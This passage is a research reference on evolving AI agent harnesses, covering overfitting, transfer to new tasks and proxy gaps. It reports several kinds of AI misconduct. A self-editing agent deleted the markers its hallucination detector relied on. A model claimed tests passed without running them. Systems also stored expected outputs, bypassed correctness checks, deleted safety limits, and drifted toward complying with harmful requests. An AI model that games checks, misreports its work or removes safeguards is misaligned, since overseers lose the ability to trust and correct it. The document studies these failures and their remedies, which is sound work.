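The Bayes gate can also do badly when its pilot is poor. Its worst result was on GSM8K, where its estimates of μ and s came from a single run and it ended 5.7 points below greedy acceptance. In further tests of single decisions, estimates from a different model on the same task still helped. Estimates from a different task mostly just prevented the losses that greedy acceptance has with small selection sets, and with them the gate did no better than McNemar's test.

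Greedy acceptance replaced the incumbent 13 to 21 times per run in Shawn's experiment, which used random sampling, but only about twice per run in Hu and Tang's main study with 16 items. One possible reason is that Hu and Tang's models answered without random sampling and the search stored each result, so a lucky incumbent kept its score. If a search samples new answers from the incumbent every round, a lucky score tends to fall and more candidates can beat it. Coding agents also vary from run to run, so a search that reruns its incumbent may accept more harmful changes than Hu and Tang's searches did. A stricter rule could be more useful in that case.

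## Do the gains hold on new tasks?

Luck and adaptive overfitting both inflate scores. In adaptive overfitting, each round's edits respond to earlier results on the selection set, so the harness gradually comes to include details specific to those tasks. The score then rises faster than the agent's general ability. Rerunning the agent on the same tasks tends to lower a lucky score, but it won't remove the inflation from overfitting.

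### How the selection set leaks into the harness

Total scores alone can leak a lot of information about a test's answers. Suppose someone is answering 100 true-or-false questions and learns only the total score of each answer sheet they hand in. They fill in 101 sheets by flipping coins, and the scores scatter around 50. They then reverse every answer on the sheets that scored below 50, which raises the average score to about 54. If they now answer each question by majority vote of the 101 sheets, they will get about 79 right. But if they flipped coins again for 100 new questions, reversed the same sheets as before and took a majority vote, they would get about 50 right.

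Handing in the best single sheet would score about 63, an example of the winner's curse. The majority vote scores higher because it uses a little information from every sheet.

Blum and Hardt described this kind of attack in *The Ladder* (2015), a paper on machine learning competitions, where a public leaderboard scores entries on hidden data. Their remedy is to show a new score only if it beats the best so far by more than a set margin, and otherwise to repeat the old best. Nearly all of the coin-flip sheets would then get the same score back, so few could be singled out to combine. Blum and Hardt proved that the leaderboard's best score stays close to the truth even when there are far more entries than hidden examples.

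Dwork and colleagues (2015) proposed a similar protection in *The Reusable Holdout*. Their algorithm compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing new about the held-out data. Otherwise, it returns the held-out score with a little random noise added. Researchers can safely run many more checks this way than if they saw exact held-out scores, even when each check depends on earlier results.

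A harness search can leak information much faster than in the coin-flip example, because the proposer usually reads the tasks and the transcripts of failed runs as well as the scores. The Ladder hides small changes in the score, which can't protect tasks that the proposer has read. It would work better on a separate validation set from which the search received only scores.

Both results cover the worst case, and overfitting is often milder in ordinary use. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* cites studies that found less overfitting than the worst-case theory predicts, both on ImageNet, a heavily reused set of labelled images, and in competitions on the website Kaggle. Researchers therefore have to measure how much a harness search overfits.

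### Three tests of transfer

A developer who has evolved mini-SWE-agent on 50 bugs could test the result in three ways:

- On unseen tasks from the same benchmark, such as other bugs from the same collection. This shows whether the edits work beyond the tasks that prompted them.
- On a different benchmark, such as Terminal-Bench. This shows whether the edits help with another kind of work.
- With a different model in the same harness. This shows whether the edits fix general problems or only make up for one model's habits.

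A harness can pass one of these tests and fail another. A skill for a particular spreadsheet format might work with every model but be useless for fixing bugs.

### Sixteen evolved agents

*Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four search methods, GEPA, HyperAgents, AHE (Agentic Harness Engineering) and A-Evolve, with two harnesses on two benchmarks. AHE writes a debugging report on each task and then makes one testable change. A-Evolve turns recent runs into new guidance and accepts a change only if the validation score rises.

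The search could edit the source code of mini-SWE-agent, but in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it could change only the parts around the program, such as prompts, skills and configuration. Both agents used GPT-5.4. The benchmarks were τ³-Banking, with 97 customer service tasks at a bank, and Terminal-Bench 2, with 89 command-line tasks. The search used 50 tasks from each benchmark to guide its edits and about 20 for validation. It never used the remaining 27 tasks in τ³-Banking or the remaining 20 in Terminal-Bench 2.

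The researchers then ran the starting and final agents eight times on every task. They measured reliability, the average success rate over the eight runs, and coverage, the share of tasks solved at least once. The table gives the change in reliability on each full benchmark, in points:

| | Banking, mini-SWE-agent | Banking, Codex | Terminal-Bench, mini-SWE-agent | Terminal-Bench, Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
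| AHE | +5.4 | +5.9 | +4.4 | +2.1 |
| HyperAgents | +5.2 | +6.6 | +1.8 | +2.7 |
| A-Evolve | −1.2 | −2.2 | +2.1 | −2.0 |
| GEPA | +0.8 | −0.8 | +2.7 | −1.8 |

Reliability rose in eleven of the sixteen cases and coverage in ten. On the test tasks alone, reliability rose in ten. Averaging the results for each set across all sixteen agents gives a change of about +2.8 points on the tasks that guided the edits and +1.6 on the test tasks. AHE's gains held up best, averaging about 5.8 points on the tasks that guided the edits and 5.1 on the test tasks. Each combination had only one search and at most 27 test tasks, so individual results are unreliable, but AHE improved on the test tasks in all four of its combinations.

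Every evolved agent also lost some tasks that the starting agent had solved at least once. Each lost between 2 and 10 tasks and gained between 1 and 15. With HyperAgents and mini-SWE-agent on the banking tasks, reliability rose by 5.2 points while the agent gained 13 tasks and lost 10.

Some of this turnover is due to chance. An agent with a 10% chance of solving a task will solve it at least once in eight runs 57% of the time. Even if the agent never changed, about a quarter of such tasks would seem lost, because the agent would solve them at least once in one set of eight runs and never in the next. Larger changes on single tasks are harder to explain by chance. With GEPA and Codex, successes on a database recovery task rose from none to seven because the evolved agent copied a log file before inspecting it, while the original agent had destroyed the log. On a graphics task, successes fell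 from six to one. In the run the researchers examined, the evolved agent submitted a program that depended on a file missing from the test environment.

Eight of the eleven more reliable agents also cost more per run, but the higher price can be worth paying. On the banking tasks, AHE's version of mini-SWE-agent solved 56.7% of tasks at least once in four runs, at about $3.56 per task. The starting agent solved 54.6% at least once in eight runs, at about $6.23 per task. However, running an agent several times would help a bank only if it could tell which run had succeeded. Each search also cost between about $720 and $2,370.

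### Is the best agent the best parent?

Wang, Wang and colleagues also tested whether a high-scoring agent makes a good parent. For each benchmark and harness, they took the final agents from the four methods, used the same editing procedure to produce three children from each agent, and measured how much the children improved on their parent on the test tasks. The highest scorer did not produce the largest average improvement in any of the four groups. The selection rules of HyperAgents, A-Evolve and GEPA picked the best parent 18% and 9% of the time on the banking tasks, below the 25% expected from a random choice, and 60% and 56% of the time on Terminal-Bench.

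This measure is biased against high scorers. An agent with a lucky test score is more likely to rank first, and the same luck makes its children's improvement look smaller. High scorers also have less room to improve. The results still support the view behind the Huxley-Gödel Machine that an agent's own score is an unreliable guide to how well its descendants will perform, but four groups are too few to show how unreliable it is.

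The researchers then built a new method, Audit-Guided Evolution, by making four changes to A-Evolve:

- If several possible parents tie for the best score, the search prefers the one that has become worse on the fewest tasks.
- The diagnosis separates what the agent visibly did from guesses about why.
- Each edit has to name the behaviour it replaces, preserve what already works and update any other files it affects.
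- The search accepts a candidate with the same score as its parent if the candidate costs less to run.

The new method raised reliability by 6.6 and 7.9 points on the banking tasks and by 5.9 and 3.5 on Terminal-Bench, more than any of the original four methods each time. It also lost fewer covered tasks than A-Evolve in three of the four settings and the same number in the other. But these scores cover the full benchmarks, including the tasks used in the search. The researchers also designed the changes after studying results on the same benchmarks, including the test tasks. What they learned about those tasks could have shaped the method, so a new benchmark would be a fairer test.

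### Do evolved skills work on new tasks?

*Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (Piao, Wang and Chen, 2026) compared five methods, including GEPA, that repeatedly revise a skill with a skill that the model wrote once and never revised. The study used the same model (Qwen3-Coder-480B), agent and tasks for every method, and withheld the test tasks until each method had chosen its final skill. The six benchmarks covered spreadsheets, two kinds of biomedical programming, software bugs, scientific visualisation and health questions.

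This produced 36 results, one for each method on each benchmark. In 21 of them, the skill beat the agent without a skill on the training tasks. Of these 21 skills, five kept the whole gain on the test tasks, 13 kept part of it and three kept none. To measure what carried over, Piao and colleagues used

retention = test gain − training gain

where each gain is measured against the agent without a skill. A score of zero means the whole gain carried over. This comparison allows for differences in difficulty. On the spreadsheet benchmark, every evolved skill scored at least 17.5 points lower on the test tasks than in training, but the agent without a skill also dropped by 15 points, so most of the smallest drops came from harder tasks. Retention ranged from +3.4 to −15.0 points.

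So 18 of the 21 skills still helped on new tasks. The clearest success was on the health questions, where the test covered medical specialties that never appeared in training. The agent scored 23.9% without a skill and between 28.6% and 32.4% with skills from the existing methods. But on one of the biomedical benchmarks, no existing method beat the agent without a skill. In ten of the 36 results, the test score was lower with a skill than without one.

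Some of the lost gains were probably noise. Choosing the 21 skills that improved in training favours those with lucky training scores, and the test sets had only 17 to 40 tasks. The edits to one skill give better evidence of overfitting. An early edit added general checks on the output files, which raised the training score by only 2.5 points but the test score by 10. A later edit told the agent to create a summary file for every task, instead of only when the task required one. This raised the training score by 5 points but lowered the test score by 5.

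Making a skill more general doesn't always help. In *Beneath the Surface*, generic reminders to check tools and verify results left reliability almost unchanged with mini-SWE-agent and lowered it with Codex. Fifteen of 16 specific changes from the evolved agents did better than the matching generic reminder. A useful edit can describe a specific problem in detail, as long as it also states when the advice applies.

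A language model that read the finished skills picked the one with the better test result in 108 of 126 pairs. It was much worse at judging single edits. Its predictions correlated at 0.39 with the edits' actual effects on test scores for spreadsheet tasks, and at about zero for biomedical tasks. A search can therefore use a language model to spot an overfitted skill, but checking whether an edit helps still requires running the agent.

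Piao and colleagues propose keeping a guide to writing skills instead of the skills themselves. For each new task, the model follows the guide to write a fresh skill, then throws it away, so file names and other details can't build up from one task to the next. The search keeps an edit to the guide only if it fixes more than twice as many validation tasks as it breaks. This method had the highest test score on all six benchmarks, by between 4.3 and 22.5 points. Unlike the other methods, however, it made an extra model call for each task, checked its output and could retry once, so part of the lead may come from the extra computation.

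### When the held-out tasks share the same shortcut

A held-out set from the same benchmark can also miss overfitting. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) evolved harnesses on LiveMath, a multiple-choice maths benchmark. In 21 of the 35 questions used for the search, one option was a statement that another option was correct but a stronger result could be proven, and that option was always the right answer. Three search methods produced harnesses that used this pattern. One added code to match the wording, one made choosing that option a default rule in a skill, and one added an instruction to choose it without solving the problem.

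The held-out questions contained the same pattern. With one small model, the evolved harness correctly answered all 53 test questions that included the option, but only 22 of the other 71. Its overall test score therefore greatly overstated its ability to solve the problems.

Ding and colleagues separated such shortcuts from other gains by building two more versions of each agent. One was the starting harness with as much computation per task as the evolved harness used. The other was the evolved harness with any shortcuts they found switched off. They then split the gain on the selection set into three parts:

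- Overfitting is the drop in score when the shortcuts are switched off.
- Extra computation is the gain from giving the starting harness the larger budget.
- The remainder is whatever neither explains, and is the most that could come from a generally better harness.

Of the 25 combinations of model, benchmark and search method tested, 21 had a statistically significant gain. On average, overfitting explained 54% of the gain and extra computation 14%, but these shares varied widely. On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, some evolved harnesses had become fixed programs that never called the language model. On SWE-bench Verified, the part of the gain that neither factor explained averaged about 90% over the five significant results.

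A large remainder doesn't guarantee transfer to new tasks. Two of those five SWE-bench harnesses did worse than the starting harness on held-out tasks, even though the researchers found no shortcuts in them. Overfitting can be spread across many reasonable-looking instructions. Choosing the final harness by its validation score instead of its search score raised the average held-out result on SWE-bench by 8.5 points. But across all 16 combinations in this comparison, it helped in ten and hurt in six.

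What counts as overfitting also depends on how the developer will use the agent. The ALFWorld harnesses stored facts such as where to look for a tomato, and they scored almost perfectly on held-out tasks, including some types of chore not used in the search. A developer who needed an agent only for that game could reasonably keep these harnesses, but they would be little use in a real kitchen with different objects and commands.

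### Do the edits work on other benchmarks and models?

Wang, Wang and colleagues tested their sixteen agents on new benchmarks without further changing them. They ran the eight banking agents on τ²-bench, which covers customer service for shops, airlines and telephone companies, and the eight Terminal-Bench agents on DeepSWE, a set of long software projects.

On τ²-bench, coverage fell for seven of the eight agents, but by no more than 1 point. The starting agents already covered over 96% of the tasks, so coverage had little room to rise. Reliability rose by 0.8 to 2.7 points for all four versions of mini-SWE-agent and fell for three of the four versions of Codex.

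On DeepSWE, coverage rose for seven of the eight agents. AHE with Codex had the largest gain, from 77.0% to 85.0%, but its reliability barely changed, from 45.1% to 45.0%. The evolved agent solved a wider range of tasks over eight runs but was no more likely to succeed in a single run. HyperAgents with Codex raised reliability by 3.1 points and coverage by 6.2. All four versions of mini-SWE-agent became slightly less reliable. The average change in reliability over all sixteen transfers was close to zero.

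Other searches have produced agents with larger gains on new benchmarks, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench agent on Polyglot. The agents in *Beneath the Surface* began with stronger harnesses and a newer model, which probably left fewer general problems to fix.

The evidence from changing the model is also fairly positive, though older. GEPA's prompts and the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench harness still helped when researchers switched models. *Beneath the Surface* and the skills study each used a single model to run the agents, so they don't test transfer between models.

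### Is evolution better than trying again?

Instead of evolving a harness, a developer could spend the money on more attempts at each task. This is a form of test-time scaling, which means using more computation while the agent works, without changing the model. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, compared the two approaches on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini. They used AHE for evolution but turned off its search for existing harnesses elsewhere.

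Each method had a budget of five attempts per task. Parallel sampling makes five independent attempts and picks one. In sequential refinement, each attempt builds on the one before. Harness evolution runs five successive versions of a shared harness, while harness scaling revises the harness separately for every task. The table gives average success rates in percent. In the first column, the methods have no access to the tests. In the second they do, and a task counts as solved if any of the five attempts passes.

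| | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 85.6 |

A single attempt succeeded about 68% of the time with the starting harness and 69.7% of the time with the harness evolved when tests guided the search. Most of the apparent gain from evolution therefore came from having several attempts to choose from.

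The comparison makes evolution look worse than it would in practice. The second column uses tests to pick out a successful attempt, but a developer with a new bug often has no such tests. In the first column, the evolutionary search has no test results to learn from, although these searches normally do. After the initial search, an evolved harness also needs only one attempt per task, whereas parallel sampling needs five. If the harness will handle thousands of tasks, even a small gain could justify a search that uses a lot of compute.

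To test whether the gain carries over to new tasks, Wang, Zhu and colleagues evolved a harness on 45 tasks, chose a version using ten more and tested it on the remaining 34. The average success rate was 63.2% before and after evolution. One model gained 1.2 points, one stayed the same and one lost 1.4. With 34 tasks and two runs, this result can't rule out a gain of several points. AHE did better on the held-out Terminal-Bench tasks in *Beneath the Surface*, where the search was longer and the model ran each test task eight times, but there were only 20 such tasks. The two studies leave the size of AHE's gain on new command-line tasks uncertain.

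*Harness-Delta Attribution* found that extra computation also explained much of the gain on CREATE, a test of creative associations. Giving the starting harness the same amount of computation as the evolved one recovered 49% of the gain with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 75% with Claude Opus 4.8. With a Qwen model, the starting harness did better than the evolved one.

Evolution scored higher on long games, where an agent can learn from continuous feedback. Wang, Zhu and colleagues compared sequential refinement with harness scaling on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, which are new to the player and come without instructions. Scores depend on how far the agent gets and how few actions it needs compared with humans. With harness scaling, Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 43.3 to 77.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra from 21.1 to 38.2. The agents wrote useful tools, including one that shows what changed between two frames.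 On five longer games and simulations from EdgeBench, the average gains were 6.4 points with Claude Opus 4.8 and 3.9 with GPT-5.4.

In these experiments, the agent adapted its harness to the same game that produced its score. The results show that harness changes can help an agent learn an unfamiliar task, but not that the same changes would help with another game. *Evo-Bench* (2026) also reports that doubling the search time from 24 to 48 hours steadily raised the overall scores of the two models tested, Qwen3.7-Max and GLM-5.2. That experiment compared long searches with short ones, so it doesn't show whether the extra time would have been better spent on more attempts.

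### How often do published studies check?

Many studies of self-improving AI leave out the tests that could settle these questions. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* examined 114 of them, covering systems that change their weights as well as those that change their harness. An AI assistant made the first reading, and a person then independently checked a random sample. A third reader settled the 177 disagreements between them and sided with the person in 174. The checked sample is therefore more trustworthy, although only 29 of its studies remained in the final count:

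| Share of studies reporting each check (%) | Checked sample, 29 studies | Other 85 studies |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks never used for selection | 41 | 64 |
| At least two independently tested repeats of the whole search | 14 | 25 |
| A baseline with an equal budget | 34 | 32 |
| A null control | 28 | 15 |

In the checked sample, 59% of the studies didn't clearly report a fully held-out test, 86% lacked repeated searches and 66% lacked an equal-budget baseline. The 59% includes studies that held out only some tasks or didn't explain how they used them. The other 41% did report a fully held-out test, but the sample is small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 59%.

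Testing one evolved harness ten times shows how much its score varies, but only repeating the search can show whether the method would find another good harness. The cost of a second search probably explains some of the gap.

A null control runs the search with shuffled feedback or with proposals that can't help, to see how much the score rises anyway. Suppose a greedy search tests 99 proposals that are all exactly as good as the starting version. If their errors are independent, it will accept about four of them, and the score will rise by about 2.5 standard errors. With 50 tasks and a success rate of 50%, that is an apparent gain of nearly 18 points. The apparent gain is usually smaller in practice because the proposals are tested on the same tasks. A null control measures it directly.

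Better-known work has similar gaps. The audit also covered 20 established studies, including STOP, the Darwin Gödel Machine and HyperAgents. All but one tested the final system on at least partly held-out tasks. But only five reported independently tested repeats of the whole search, and only four compared the search with a baseline that had the same budget.

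## What happens when the score misses what was wanted?

Held-out tasks can expose luck and overfitting, but developers usually score them with the same checker that guided the search. If that checker passes work it should fail, the held-out score will be wrong in the same way. This error is the proxy gap. Unlike noise, it doesn't shrink as the developer adds tasks and runs. A more precise score makes the search more likely to pick a candidate that benefits from the gap.

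### Why more tasks can make the choice worse

Suppose agent A truly fixes 50% of bugs. Agent B fixes 45% and gets another 10% past the tests through a flaw in the checker, so it passes 55% in total. The table shows how often B would outscore A if each agent ran on its own random sample of tasks, counting a tie as half a win:

| Tasks per agent | With a sound checker | With the flawed checker |
|---|---|---|
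| 50 | 31% | 69% |
| 200 | 16% | 84% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 99% |

Testing on more tasks makes the worse agent, B, less likely to win with a sound checker, but almost certain to win with the flawed one. With the flawed checker and 50 tasks, A still has about a three in ten chance of winning because of noise. A search that replaces A with B will record a gain of about 5 points, but the agent's real ability will fall by 5 points.

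A flaw affects selection only if some candidates gain more from it than others. If A also got an extra 10% past the tests, it would keep its lead. Hu and Tang's formula for the reliability of a score, h², can include this effect. Let s be the standard deviation of the candidates' true effects, e the noise, and g the standard deviation of what they gain from flaws. If those gains are unrelated to the true effects,

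h² = s² / (s² + g² + e²)

In the earlier example with s = 2 points, h² was 0.14 with 40 tasks and 0.72 with 640. If g is also 2 points, these fall to 0.12 and 0.42. Adding more tasks brings e towards zero, but h² never exceeds 0.5, so on average flaws and noise together make up at least half of the best candidate's lead over the typical proposal. The share due to flaws rises towards half as the number of tasks grows.

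### Goodhart's law

The general principle is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. Its usual wording comes from Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen:

- Regressional: the score reflects the goal plus something else, so choosing the highest score also selects for the something else. The winner's curse is the case where the something else is noise.
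- Extremal: the score tracks the goal over the usual range but not beyond it. Among compilers that people write, those that pass more tests are usually better, but a search can produce programs that no person would write.
- Causal: the score and the goal normally rise together, but raising the score directly doesn't advance the goal. Deleting an error message from a log leaves the error in place.
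- Adversarial: someone with a different goal learns how the score works and exploits it.

Adding tasks reduces only the part of the regressional form that comes from noise. Agent B's extra passes fit the causal form best, because fixing the bug is normally what makes the tests pass, and the flaw lets an agent pass them without fixing the bug. A proposer that can read the checker's code comes close to the adversarial form, even though nobody set it up as an opponent.

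### Flaws that searches have found

Evolutionary searches exploited faulty scores long before language models wrote the mutations. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects cases from many researchers. In one, a search had to repair a broken sorting program, and the score measured whether the output was in order. The search produced a program that always returned an empty list, which has no items out of order.

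A similar failure affected the AI CUDA Engineer, which Sakana AI announced in February 2025. This system used language models and evolutionary search to write faster code for graphics processors, with reported speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. Outside users tested the code and found some of it much slower than claimed. Sakana then acknowledged that the system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let some programs avoid the correctness check, and said it would revise its results.

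*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that found an honest solution first and then passed over it. The task was to write a compiler for the C programming language. One version was a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Another version stored the expected outputs for the visible tests and looked them up, so it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search chose the second version because only the visible tests counted toward the score.

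### The hallucination experiment

*Darwin Gödel Machine* gives the most detailed example in a self-editing agent and calls the problem objective hacking. The researchers used their search, in which coding agents edit their own code and branch from an archive, to fix a fault in the agent rather than to raise its coding score. When the message history grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote a tool call and its result as plain text without calling the tool. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it had not run any.

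To detect this, the harness added special markers to its log whenever a tool really ran. If the markers appeared in text the model wrote itself, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent could earn up to 1 point per task for avoiding such hallucinations. Once it had none, it could earn up to 1 more for using tools in every call to the model. The final score was the average over the tasks, up to 2.0.

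The search ran for 150 iterations and tested each version on only three SWE-bench tasks. The researchers thought three were enough because a version that hallucinated on one task would probably do so on others. Two versions stood out:

- Version 96 scored 1.67, the second-highest score, by partly solving the problem. Its ancestors had first improved the logging so that the agent could detect hallucinations better. Later edits tried different remedies, such as deleting an imitated tool call from the text when no tool had run.
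- Version 114 scored 2.0 after only two edits. The second edit removed the markers from the log, despite an instruction not to change them. The model could still hallucinate, but the detector had nothing left to find.

Testing version 114 on 300 tasks instead of three would not have exposed the problem, because the version would have left no markers on any of them. The search's rules would have made it the winner. The researchers found the problem in its code.

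The edit would also have been easy to miss, because replacing the markers with a more structured log format looks like ordinary tidying to anyone who doesn't know that the detector needs them. The agent may not have intended to defeat the detector, but selection favours an edit that raises the score whether or not the proposer meant to cheat.

The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agent while it edited itself, and they report that objective hacking was more frequent when the code was visible. They don't give rates, so we don't know how much hiding the code helped. It also didn't protect the markers, which were in code that the agent could edit.

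### How often do searches game their score?

An earlier study by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, measured how common the problem is. It was presented at an ICLR workshop in 2026. Despite the title, the agent improved a separate program for each task, not itself. It did this over 100 steps, using a tree search that saw only a public score. The researchers then checked the results with a private score that was closer to the real goal.

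The study used two sets of tasks. In 43 tasks from Kernel-Bench, the agent wrote code for graphics processors. The public score was the code's speed when run alone, and the private score was the speed of training a whole model with that code. In ten tasks from ALE-Bench, the agent improved algorithms for problems such as scheduling and packing. For these tasks, the public score used a few test cases and the private score used the full set. The study counted a result as reward hacking if the public score improved and the private score didn't.

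By this definition, 73.8% of the Kernel-Bench results and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench results were reward hacking. The three models ranked in opposite orders on the two benchmarks. Without any countermeasure, GPT-5.1-Codex had the lowest rate on Kernel-Bench (70.5%) and the highest on ALE-Bench (55.7%), while Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest on Kernel-Bench (84.0%) and the lowest on ALE-Bench (33.3%).

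The problem grew with longer searches. On Kernel-Bench, the share of tasks with a public gain exceeded the share with a private gain by 26.4 percentage points at step 10 and by 57.8 at step 100. Zhao and colleagues suggest that most of the real improvements come in the early steps, and that later steps increasingly raise only the public score.

The definition is broad, and these rates probably overstate deliberate cheating. Suppose an agent legitimately doubles the speed of an operation that takes up 1% of training time. Training becomes about 0.5% faster, but a small measurement error could make it look no faster, and the study would then count the change as reward hacking. On ALE-Bench, the researchers describe the hacking as overfitting to the public test cases. The rates are better read as the share of public gains that didn't carry over to the real goal, for whatever reason.

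Zhao and colleagues also tested a countermeasure called retrospection. At certain points, the model reviewed the history of the search, including its code changes and scores, and judged whether it was exploiting the benchmark. If it concluded that it was, later prompts included a warning. The score itself stayed the same. The table gives the reward hacking rate in percent, averaged over the three models:

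| When the model reviewed its work | Kernel-Bench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5 | 44.1 |
| After 10% of steps, at random | 81.6 | 39.8 |
| After 15% of steps, at random | 61.5 | 42.7 |
| After 20% of steps, at random | 79.9 | 53.6 |
| After each new best public score | 59.1 | 64.8 |

On Kernel-Bench, two of the four schedules cut the rate by 17 to 19 points and the other two did nothing. Reviewing 15% of steps helped while reviewing 10% or 20% didn't, which is hard to explain, so that result needs repeating. On ALE-Bench, the schedule that worked best on Kernel-Bench raised the rate by more than 20 points. A developer could not choose a schedule from these results and expect it to work on a new task. The score also still rewards the exploit, which works against the warnings.

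SpecBench, the later benchmark, separates deliberate exploits from ordinary failures. It has 30 large programming tasks, such as building a database or an operating system kernel. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine those features without adding requirements. Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but the hidden scores varied widely. Among the worst tenth of results, the gap between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

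Deliberate exploits like the stored compiler outputs were rare in SpecBench. More often, an agent built each feature separately and the features didn't work together. One database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the part that grouped results couldn't handle columns from a joined table. A better design would not have scored higher in the search, since this one already passed every visible test.

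Adding visible tests that combined features didn't reliably close the gap. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, grew by 25 points on the C compiler, and barely changed on several other tasks. Better tests seem to help most when the agent could already do the work and lacked only the incentive.

### Properties that no one scored

A score can also miss something because nobody thought to test it. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. Its developers had tested it on more than 900 C programs, and it passed every test. On SpecBench's hidden tests, it handled over 97% of the valid programs that combined several features. But it also accepted many invalid programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that defines the same variable twice. The original tests contained only valid programs, so the compiler could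 get a perfect score without detecting errors.

Safety is often missing from a score in the same way. SWE-bench doesn't test whether a coding agent refuses to write malware, so an edit that makes the agent more likely to comply won't lower its score. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "misevolution" for harmful changes that arise as an agent improves itself. The paper tests changes to the model's weights and to the agent's workflow, memory and tools.

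The workflow experiment is the closest to the searches described in this reference. It used AFlow to search over the sequence of steps an agent follows, starting with a single step in which the model, Qwen2.5-72B, wrote an answer. AFlow ran for 20 iterations and scored workflows only on ordinary programming problems. The researchers then gave the first and best workflows requests for harmful code. From the first workflow to the best, the refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the share of requests that produced working harmful code rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

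Nothing in the evolved workflow looked dangerous. The model wrote three answers, and a final step combined them or picked the best, which is a sensible way to solve programming problems. But when the request was harmful, that step tended to select the most complete answer. In one case, it chose a program that communicated with an attacker's server over one that only printed messages simulating that communication.

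Memory had a similar effect. A coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and wrote down strategies from its experience. Adding these strategies to its prompt lowered its refusal rate on harmful requests from 99.4% to 54.4% and raised the share of successful attacks from 0.6% to 20.6%, with no change to its weights. We can't tell from this comparison whether the content of the strategies caused the change or whether any block of coding advice would have had the same effect, but either would matter to a developer who stores such advice.

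Agents can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. In a simulated customer service job, an agent behaved acceptably for more than 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. By round 60, its safety on the test questions had collapsed. In a larger test, researchers wrote memories of past success for 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance. Leading models repeated what had succeeded before, against the interests of the user or the business, in more than 60% of cases, and never did so without the memories. Because the researchers wrote the memories, the test doesn't measure how often an agent would form them in practice.

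A tool can be safe for its first purpose and unsafe when an agent reuses it. In one example, an agent wrote a tool to hide names and phone numbers in customer records. It later used the tool on medical records, where ages and postcodes could still identify patients. Shao and colleagues also tested eight models on 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair gave the agent a reason to write a tool, and the second involved a security risk. On average across the models, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. This figure doesn't show whether reuse made the agents less safe, because an agent that wrote new code for every task might make the same mistakes.

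Simple instructions only partly reversed the drop in refusals. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Adding a safety instruction to the last step of the evolved workflow raised its refusal rate from 5.6% to 13.1%.

A search that can edit the whole harness may also remove safeguards directly, as GPT-4 did when it deleted limits from STOP's code. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) warns of this risk and keeps all its safeguards in parts of the harness the agent can't change. This protects safeguards written as code, but not a model's tendency to refuse, which depends on everything in its prompt.

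### Selecting for safety as well as ability

If a search erodes whatever it doesn't score, one remedy is to score safety too. Robeyns and colleagues suggest adding safety tests to the benchmarks for their self-improving agent, so that each version would have to pass them before editing the next. Rosser and Foerster (2025) go further in *AgentBreeder* by making safety one of the search's goals.

AgentBreeder evolves harnesses that coordinate several language model calls. It starts with seven designs by people, such as one in which models debate an answer. In each of 20 generations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes ten new harnesses in this way:

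1. Score every new harness on a capability benchmark and a safety benchmark.
2. Group all the harnesses so far by the similarity of their names and code.
3. Within each group, keep those that no other member beats on one measure without doing worse on the other.
4. Draw parents at random from these, then mutate one parent or combine two.

The grouping keeps different designs in the search, and the third step stops a large gain in ability from hiding a loss of safety. For the safety score, a language model judged the harness's replies to adversarial requests against a list of principles.

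Rosser and Foerster ran separate searches on DROP (reading comprehension), MMLU (general knowledge) and GPQA (graduate-level science). For each search, the table compares the evolved harness that had the best combined result with a simple starting design that prompts the model to reason step by step. All figures are percentages on test questions the search had not used. The helpfulness figures come from a separate benchmark.

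| | Capability | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, starting design | 66.6 | 29.2 | 86.8 |
| DROP, evolved | 62.0 | 86.0 | 83.6 |
| MMLU, starting design | 80.0 | 29.2 | 86.8 |
| MMLU, evolved | 84.0 | 84.4 | 76.0 |
| GPQA, starting design | 31.2 | 29.2 | 86.8 |
| GPQA, evolved | 36.8 | 49.2 | 86.8 |

The paper reports an average relative increase in safety of 79.4% over the safest starting design, which scored 40.8%. The increase varied widely between searches. Safety roughly doubled in the DROP and MMLU searches but rose by only about a fifth in the GPQA search.

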